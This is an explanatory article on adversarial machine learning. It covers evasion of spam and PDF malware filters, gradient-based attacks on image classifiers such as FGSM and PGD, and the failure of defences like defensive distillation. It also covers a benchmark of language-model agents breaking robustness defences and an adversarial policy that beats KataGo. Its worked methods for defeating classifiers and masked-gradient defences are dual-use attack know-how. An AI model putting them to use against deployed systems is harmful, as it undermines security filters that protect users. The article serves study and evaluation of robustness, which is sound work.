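# Adversarial machine learning and its use in validating AI systems

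## What adversarial machine learning is and what it means to validate an AI system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered or chosen to make a model give a wrong output. One of the oldest kinds is a spam email with a few innocent words added at the bottom, which gets past a filter that would have blocked the original.

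Developers usually judge a model by the share of examples it gets right on a test set, which they keep out of training. That share is a fair estimate of future performance as long as future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. An attacker breaks this condition by searching for inputs on which the model fails. Engineers now run the same search to find those failures before release.

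### How a classifier works and how an attacker uses it

A classifier takes an input, computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the label. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. A common unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

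Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes an image of three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and decides between "stop sign" and "other":

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- score s = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1, with the label "stop sign" if s is positive

For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), h₁ is 0.3. The sum inside h₂ is −0.2, so h₂ is 0. The score is 0.2, and the label is "stop sign".

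The loss is large when the model is wrong and small when it is right by a wide margin. If the image shows a stop sign, a common choice is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which here comes to 0.60. In training, developers adjust the network's weights to lower the average loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To choose the adjustments, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For this image, the gradient is (−0.90, 0.45, 0.45). The unit h₂ contributes nothing to it because a small change to the image leaves that unit at zero.

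So the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the other two. Changing each pixel by 0.06 gives (0.54, 0.46, 0.56), which lowers h₁ to 0.06 and the score to −0.04, and the label becomes "other".

### The spam filters

The first targets were simpler. A naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, turns the ratio into a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Anyone who knows which words the filter treats as strong signs of legitimate mail can add them to a message until its total is low enough to pass. Paul Graham, an early advocate of such filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not know which words to add, because the most innocent ones are the names of friends and terms used at work, which differ for every recipient.

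John Graham-Cumming, in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), quotes that argument and reviews the evidence on it, including two attacks on the POPFile filter that he had presented at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, the spammer added random words without feedback, and 0.04% of the altered spam got through. In the second, each message contained a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetched from the sender's server when it displayed the message, so the spammer knew which messages had got through. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those messages. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile. He called the attack impractical, and users can stop it by switching off remote images, but it answers Graham's argument by showing that a spammer with feedback does not have to guess which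 words will work.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains when a message gets through but loses some of that gain with each change to the message. They assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spams. It missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates the probability that an innocent-looking message is a disguised spam. That filter missed 93. When they let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached a stable state. Words that had worked for the spammer stopped working after the filter's next update, dropped out of use, and became useful again a round later.

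Real spammers do not know the filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed an attacker who learns about the filter by sending messages to a test account behind it and observing which ones it blocks. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message that passes and lists the words by which it differs from the spam the attacker wants to send. It removes these differences one at a time, or replaces two of them with one new difference, and keeps each change if the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters that check only whether each word is present, the resulting message requires at most twice the minimum number of word changes needed to get the spam past the filter.

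They tried it on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words to draw on, the median disguise took 34 changes and about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 queries against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them by a different training method. (The medians leave out runs in which the algorithm found no starting point, 16% of all runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.)

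Which of the two filters is safer depends on whether the attacker can query it. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes when both blocked the same share of legitimate mail, which made it the better filter by the usual standard. But it also gave some features very large weights. The feature that most strongly marked a message as legitimate supplied 63% of what a typical blocked spam needed to pass, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Spammers who had to guess which words would make their mail look legitimate had a somewhat easier time with naive Bayes, while those who could query the filter needed far fewer changes to get past the maximum entropy filter.

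In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field's beginning to this work on spam. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, when attacks on deep image classifiers became widely known.

All these attacks are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to obtain its parameters, its architecture or a working copy of it. In a privacy attack, the attacker recovers information about the training data, such as whether it included a certain patient's record. These terms are standard, though Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, count model extraction as a privacy attack. Evasion is the most directly relevant to validation because it exposes failures in the system as users will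 receive it.

### Threat models and perturbation sets

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or one particular label. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only query the model and see its outputs, although Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data its developers used. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it because they want to test the worst case.

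What the attacker may change defines the perturbation set: all the altered inputs that the attacker is allowed to use. In the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues it held, for each spam, every version with up to 20 added words. For images, researchers usually take every image within some distance epsilon of the original, and they mostly use one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two altered versions of the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), both of which the small network labels "other", show that the choice matters:

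| Altered image | Changes | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.54, 0.46, 0.56) | −0.06, +0.06, +0.06 | 0.06 | √(0.0036 + 0.0036 + 0.0036) ≈ 0.104 |
| B: (0.53, 0.435, 0.535) | −0.07, +0.035, +0.035 | 0.07 | √(0.0049 + 0.0012 + 0.0012) ≈ 0.086 |

Image A is closer to the original by L-infinity distance, and image B is closer by L2 distance. An attacker may use only A under an L-infinity limit of 0.065, and only B under an L2 limit of 0.09.

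Neither distance measures whether the picture still shows the same thing, which is what people care about. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value, but nobody would notice. The distances are popular because they are easy to calculate with and because, for a small enough epsilon, everyone agrees on the right label.

### Robust accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. If an image has a million permitted alterations and the model misclassifies just one of them, the image counts as a failure for robust accuracy.

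The spam figures show how much average and robust accuracy can differ. Naive Bayes mislabelled 94 spams and 2 legitimate messages out of 2,893, an average accuracy of 96.7%. Under attack it mislabelled all 481 spams and the same 2 legitimate messages, so its robust accuracy was 83.3%, slightly below the 83.4% accuracy of having no filter.

The improved filter missed 93 spams when it faced only the disguises of a spammer who believed that ordinary naive Bayes was still in place. The test didn't cover every message with up to 20 added words, so the result can't be read in the same way, as a robust accuracy of nearly 97%. A fair trial needs an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Dalvi and colleagues left finding the best strategy against their new filter to future work.

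The same caution applies to any figure that comes from an attack. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%. A better attack might succeed on 70, which would lower that limit to 30%. Guaranteeing that no future attack will lower a figure requires a proof.

### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running a system on selected inputs and checking the outputs. An attack is a test whose inputs are especially well chosen to expose failures. Verification proves that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise written statement of what the system must do for which inputs. According to Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, verification provides a guarantee but requires so much computation that it struggles with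 large networks, while testing can handle large networks but provides no guarantee.

In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) formulate robustness the way engineers do when verifying other systems. The network is the system, the attacker is its environment, and the specification is the property that must hold whatever the environment does. For an original image x and a network f, a typical specification is that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance epsilon of x. An attack looks for an x′ that violates this specification, and verification shows that none exists.

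For the three-pixel network the proof is short. Let each pixel change by at most 0.04.

1. The sum 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ starts at 0.3 and can fall by at most 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, so h₁ is at least 0.14.
2. The sum x₂ − x₁ starts at −0.2 and can rise by at most 0.08, so h₂ stays at zero.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.14 − 0.1 = 0.04, and the label is "stop sign" throughout.

The set contains infinitely many images, and these three lines settle all of them.

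A verifier is a program that tries to find either such a proof or an input that violates the specification. It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds one or the other. The method above is sound but generally not complete, because it takes the worst case for each unit separately. In a larger network, different units may reach their worst cases on different images, so the calculated minimum can fall below zero even though no image in the set has a negative score. The verifier must then return "unknown". Users can tolerate that result, but an unsound verifier is much worse because it may report a false specification as proved.

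Validation is the process of finding out whether a system is fit for its intended use, and it includes testing and verification. Suppose a carmaker has a stop-sign recogniser and a sound verifier. The specification covers 1,000 photographs of stop signs, in which each pixel has a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255. The recogniser must still label the image "stop sign" when any or all of a photograph's pixels change by up to two brightness levels. The verifier proves that it does so for all 1,000 photographs.

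The recogniser may still be useless. A program that outputs "stop sign" for every image meets the specification, but a car that relied on it would brake where there was no stop sign. The carmaker can fix that by adding photographs of other things. But if the photographer went out only on clear days, a sign half covered in snow lies outside every perturbation set. So does a sign with black and white stickers on it, because a sticker changes a small group of pixels by far more than two steps. Vassilev and colleagues list such stickers among the attacks that work on physical objects. The proof remains correct in all these cases. The fault is in the specification, and a verifier cannot detect it because it only checks whether the recogniser meets that specification.

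Interpretability research explains a model's outputs by what happens inside it. For example, researchers might find that one unit in the recogniser responds to red areas and another to the letters of the word STOP. A finding like that can lead testers to inputs nobody had thought to specify, such as a red poster with the same four letters.

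## Image classifiers: how attacks were developed and why most early defences failed

A linear spam filter gives each word a fixed weight, so an attacker only has to find the words with the most useful weights. A neural network is harder to attack this way because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. In 2013 two groups showed that an attacker can solve this problem by using the gradient, which gives the effect of every input at the current point, and computing it again after each change.

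### Two attacks from 2013

One of the groups, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online in 2017. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file and turned the counts into a score, with high scores for malicious files. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the perturbation set contained only additions, up to a fixed number of keywords. The attack repeatedly computed the gradient of the score and changed the counts in the direction that lowered the score fastest, moving back to the edge of the perturbation set whenever a step led outside it.

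Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attacker did not need access to the detector's weights. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files that the target detector had labelled, and files built to fool the substitute got past the target nearly as often.

Neural networks seemed much more robust, for a reason that recurred often in later work. Their output was a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is the weighted sum that reaches the last unit. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at h = 0 but only 0.000045 at h = 10. When a network gave a file a very high probability of being malicious, the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack's objective, which favoured files that resembled legitimate ones. This term gave the attack a direction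 to follow where the curve was flat, and the attack then evaded the networks much more often, which showed that they had been vulnerable from the start.

The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change r, by L2 distance, that makes a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

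minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

This problem is too hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes r to the image x, and the second penalises any label other than l. They used a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, and searched for the value of c that gave the closest image with the label l.

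The search succeeded for every image and every network tested. It altered photographs of various objects until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, alterations averaging 0.058 made one network misclassify every image, while random noise five times as large made it misclassify only 5% of them.

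Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image built to fool one network often fools another, even one trained on different data. This effect, known as transfer, lets an attacker without access to a model practise on a substitute. The share of images that transferred between pairs of their MNIST models ranged from 2% to 87%.

### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS is slow because it needs many gradients for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that needs only one. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the n inputs. For a small change δ,

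loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L-infinity limit, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every pixel at once gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), whose gradient is (−0.90, 0.45, 0.45), the method with ε = 0.06 produces image A from the table of distances. The approximation gives a rise in loss of 0.06 × 1.80 = 0.108, and the actual rise is 0.115.

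In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The new image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough. Suppose that a score is a plain weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals ε × m × n if m is the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is

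(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If the weights are about equal, each input contributes at most a few ten-thousandths. The total is large because there are thousands of inputs and the attacker chooses the changes so that all the contributions have the same sign. Random noise does so little harm because the signs of its changes are random, so most contributions cancel and the typical shift is ε × m × √n ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the attacker's.

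A network of ReLUs behaves like a weighted sum as long as no unit switches on or off. The success of a one-step attack supports the linear explanation, as does the fact that linear models are just as easy to fool. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under FGSM with ε = 0.25. The argument explains how small changes add up, but not which patterns in the images the weights respond to.

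### Training on adversarial examples

Because FGSM takes little computation, it also made a new defence, adversarial training, practical. Developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to ordinary and FGSM images, and the error rate of one type of MNIST network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% or more.

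These figures come from the same one-step attack that supplied the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that at larger values of ε this kind of training teaches a network to recognise FGSM's particular alterations and gives it no robustness against a stronger attack. They proposed starting from a statement of what a robust model should achieve:

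minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change to each image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum represents the developer, who chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss is small enough on every image, no permitted change can alter the label the network assigns.

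To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to FGSM in many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back to the limit any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value.
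5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Testers often run the whole procedure again from new random points.

Small steps help because the gradient changes as the image changes. In the three-pixel network, the unit h₂ switches on once the second pixel is brighter than the first, and an attack that computes the gradient only once, at the original image, cannot account for that.

Madry et al. used projected gradient descent (PGD) to turn each batch of training images into adversarial examples, then adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss on those examples. Danskin's theorem implies that this also lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the attack finds the perturbation that maximises the loss and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

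The table shows the accuracy of two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each column shows the accuracy of a single network under different attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run (40 steps for MNIST, 7 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
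| PGD, long run (100 steps from 20 starting points for MNIST, 20 steps for CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Training against PGD lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% with ordinary training. It also required large networks, since small ones trained this way predicted the same class for every image.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out a few isolated points with much higher loss.

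### Defensive distillation

Most other early defences at first seemed more effective than adversarial training, but then failed. Defensive distillation is the clearest example. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and reported that it cut attack success rates to below 0.5% on MNIST and below 5% on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy.

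Defensive distillation changes the last stage of a classifier, called the softmax, which turns the scores for the labels (the logits) into probabilities. During training, the developer divides all logits by a constant T, the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The first network trained this way labels the training images with probabilities, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network learns from those softer labels at the same temperature, but runs with T = 1 in use. The softer labels were meant to produce a smoother network with fewer blind spots.

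*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined why attacks failed on these networks. A network that has to produce confident probabilities after its logits are divided by 100 learns to make the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the division is removed after training, the probabilities become extreme. If two labels have ordinary logits of 5 and 0, the second has a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. With logits of 500 and 0, the second label's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, making the gradient zero as well.

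Papernot and colleagues had used an attack that failed because it treated all changes in the logits as equally important, including changes to labels whose probability was practically zero either way. Larger logits made this weakness much worse. Vanishing probabilities did not stop the attack, because it worked with the logits themselves.

Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack with small changes. They used the gradient of the probabilities, and divided the logits by T before computing it. Dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest, so the classifier still assigns the same labels. With these changes and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the attack made the distilled network assign the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of cases, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded in 86% of cases on an ordinary network, so distillation had made the network no safer against this attack.

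A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three general attacks, one each for L2 distance, L-infinity distance and the number of changed pixels. All three succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. Carlini and Wagner also showed that an attacker can bypass the defence by building adversarial examples that fool an undefended network with high confidence, then passing them to the distilled one. They concluded that developers should find out why an attack failed before crediting their defence.

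### Masked gradients

The sigmoid in the PDF detectors and the inflated logits in distillation both stop the gradient from pointing towards adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist near the input. This is known as gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

A defence can also mask gradients by adding a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a developer protects the three-pixel network by rounding each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) now has no effect, so the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and the attack appears to fail for every ε. But image A, (0.54, 0.46, 0.56), rounds to (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), which gives a score of −0.1 and the label "other". Rounding has not made the network more robust, because with or without it, the label stays the same for any changes smaller than 0.05 per pixel and can be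 flipped by changes slightly larger than 0.05. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there and then checking the result on the defended network.

Randomness also masks gradients. If a defence alters each image at random before classifying it, a single gradient reflects only one random draw and may point in a useless direction. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradients from many draws.

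In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used methods like these on defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. They broke seven, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness. They also examined adversarial training with PGD, which did not depend on masked gradients. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. By then developers knew that they had to try adaptive attacks. The developers of these thirteen defences had tried some, but their attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence.

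Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective, and say masked gradients are the most common reason for mistaken claims. They put the number in the Athalye paper at eight. The problem persists in recent defences, including a popular type that uses an image generator to add noise to a picture and then clean it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues broke such defences in 2025 by computing the gradient through the generator correctly and testing enough random draws.

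### Standard tests and automated attackers

Much of the trouble arose because developers chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein addressed this in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss based on ratios of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a hundred leaves this loss unchanged, so the inflated logits that protected distilled networks have no effect on it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the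 developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack with a fixed perturbation set, so their scores are comparable. The scores still depend on the particular attacks used. Talluri cites a method by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

An unusual defence may still need its own attack, and writing one takes an expert. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do this. To build it, Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 preprints, used automatic filters to pick out 1,652 that might describe defences, and narrowed these by hand to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, so they ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 tidy versions of known defences that Google had published as exercises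 for students.

For each defence, an agent (a language model that can run code and read the results) receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered versions within a set distance of the originals. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The agents had to work through four stages: getting the defence running, making it differentiable so that it has a gradient, trying FGSM, and extending FGSM to an attack with many steps.

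The best agent on the published defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, found a working FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11, or about 21% of the total. It also broke 13 of the 24 student exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises (18) but fewer of the published defences (6, though a chart caption in the same paper says 9). Language models have become far better at programming since early 2025, when these models were current, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

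No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the outdated first version of TensorFlow, a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. These failures therefore do not show that the defences were strong.

### The objection from realism

Nearly all of this work assumes an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers rarely face such a limit. A spammer wants a message that sells something and does not care whether it resembles an earlier one. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

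*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) cites Gilmer and colleagues among those who find some security claims exaggerated and want clear security requirements first. But the paper gives two separate reasons to study adversarial examples. Attackers might use them, and they show that a model is not robust, which may be enough to keep it out of some applications even if nobody attacks it. For the second purpose, the set of small perturbations is a worst-case test. Every image in the set has an undisputed correct label, so if the model assigns a different one, the model is wrong.

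The objection counts against many of the security claims. Some evidence suggests that small perturbations can work outside a computer. OpenAI describes adversarial examples that still fooled a classifier when printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, including a washer that the classifier labelled a safe. This shows that the attack is possible, but not that any criminal would prefer it to a simpler one. The objection applies less to the PDF study, because Biggio and colleagues derived the perturbation set from what a malware author can do to a file.

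Testing a model on the small set of images within the 8/255 limit is useful mainly when the model fails, because it then also fails on every larger set that includes those images. A model that passes may still fail on images outside the set. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, covering many more kinds of change than a single distance limit allows. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

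### What a failed attack can prove

Failed attacks show that a model is robust only if they would have found an adversarial example had one existed, and usually nobody knows whether they would. Developers of the broken defences nevertheless concluded that their models were robust because no attack had succeeded. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels. That allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, of which twenty steps of PGD visit twenty. Following the gradient makes the search far better than chance, but masking the gradient removes that advantage.

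Simple reasoning can sometimes show that an attack must have missed adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues point to a defence whose developers tested it only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%.

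An attack sets only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Carlini and Wagner point out that a proof sets a lower limit. Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 images, and a verifier proves that no permitted change can make the classifier mislabel another 35. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because the remaining 25 images are undecided. Without a proof, the lower limit is zero, even if many attacks have failed.

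In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to devise FGSM, and Nicolas Papernot, who had helped to devise defensive distillation, argued that testing shows that at least n inputs cause a failure, while security requires confidence that at most n do. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". They wrote that models were still so easy to break that testing was enough to expose their flaws, but that as defences improved, tests would find fewer failures and researchers would need verification to judge what remained.

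Even people who understand this mistake can easily make it. In the same post, Goodfellow and Papernot presented CleverHans, their library of standard attacks, and wrote that if a defence achieves high accuracy against one of these attacks, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This contradicts their own argument. Using a standard library protects against errors in programming the attack, but a correctly programmed attack can still be the wrong one for a given defence.

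Verification was still at an early stage at the time. The first verifier for neural networks, by Pulina and Tacchella, handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one by Huang and colleagues could handle large image classifiers, but only by assuming that some units did not matter for a given image, so it would miss an adversarial example that used one of those units. Reluplex, introduced in 2017, avoided such assumptions by using the simple structure of ReLU networks.

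Goodfellow and Papernot also saw limits that a faster verifier would not remove. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and nobody can list in advance all the images a system will receive. The full region in which an image keeps its true label is presumably larger and much less regular than the neighbourhoods researchers use, and nobody knew how to specify it.

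## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

Researchers who attack image classifiers have to choose a limit on the attacker, such as ε = 8/255, and critics can call the choice unrealistic. In the board game Go, the rules allow an attacker only to place one stone or pass each turn, and failure means losing the game. The best Go programs also play far better than any human, so general weakness cannot explain their failures.

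In Go, two players, Black and White, place stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it and dead if its owner cannot save it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

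KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). KataGo then searches a tree of possible continuations. It follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, adds that position and evaluates it with the network. Each such step is called a visit. At every branching point, the search follows the move with the highest total of

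average value of the positions beyond the move + α × p × √N / (1 + n),

where p is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it so far, N is the number of visits to all the alternatives together, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits. It learned by playing against itself, with the policy learning to imitate the results of the search and the value learning to predict the winner.

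### An opponent trained against one program

An adversarial policy is a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of another program. Adam Gleave and colleagues studied such attackers in 2020, in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The programs they attacked performed below human level, so a more capable one might have resisted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the Go program KataGo. There was some reason to expect KataGo to resist, because it trained against itself and so always faced an opponent that could take advantage of its mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

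The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients through it. The attacker's own network was much smaller and started from random weights. It played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues started with early versions of KataGo. They moved on to a stronger version each time the attacker was winning often enough, then gradually increased the amount of search the strongest version used.

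The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to forbid such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a completely different strategy, which also beat the unpatched one:

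| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at about 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used 600 visits throughout. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

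This attacker is bad at Go. It lost to one of the paper's authors, a novice, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in more than 2,300 games on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat a novice.

The attacker wins by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. In a 2023 comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that such positions arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in ordinary matches. But the attacker creates these positions in almost every game. A program's average strength therefore doesn't limit how badly it can do against an opponent who chooses the positions.

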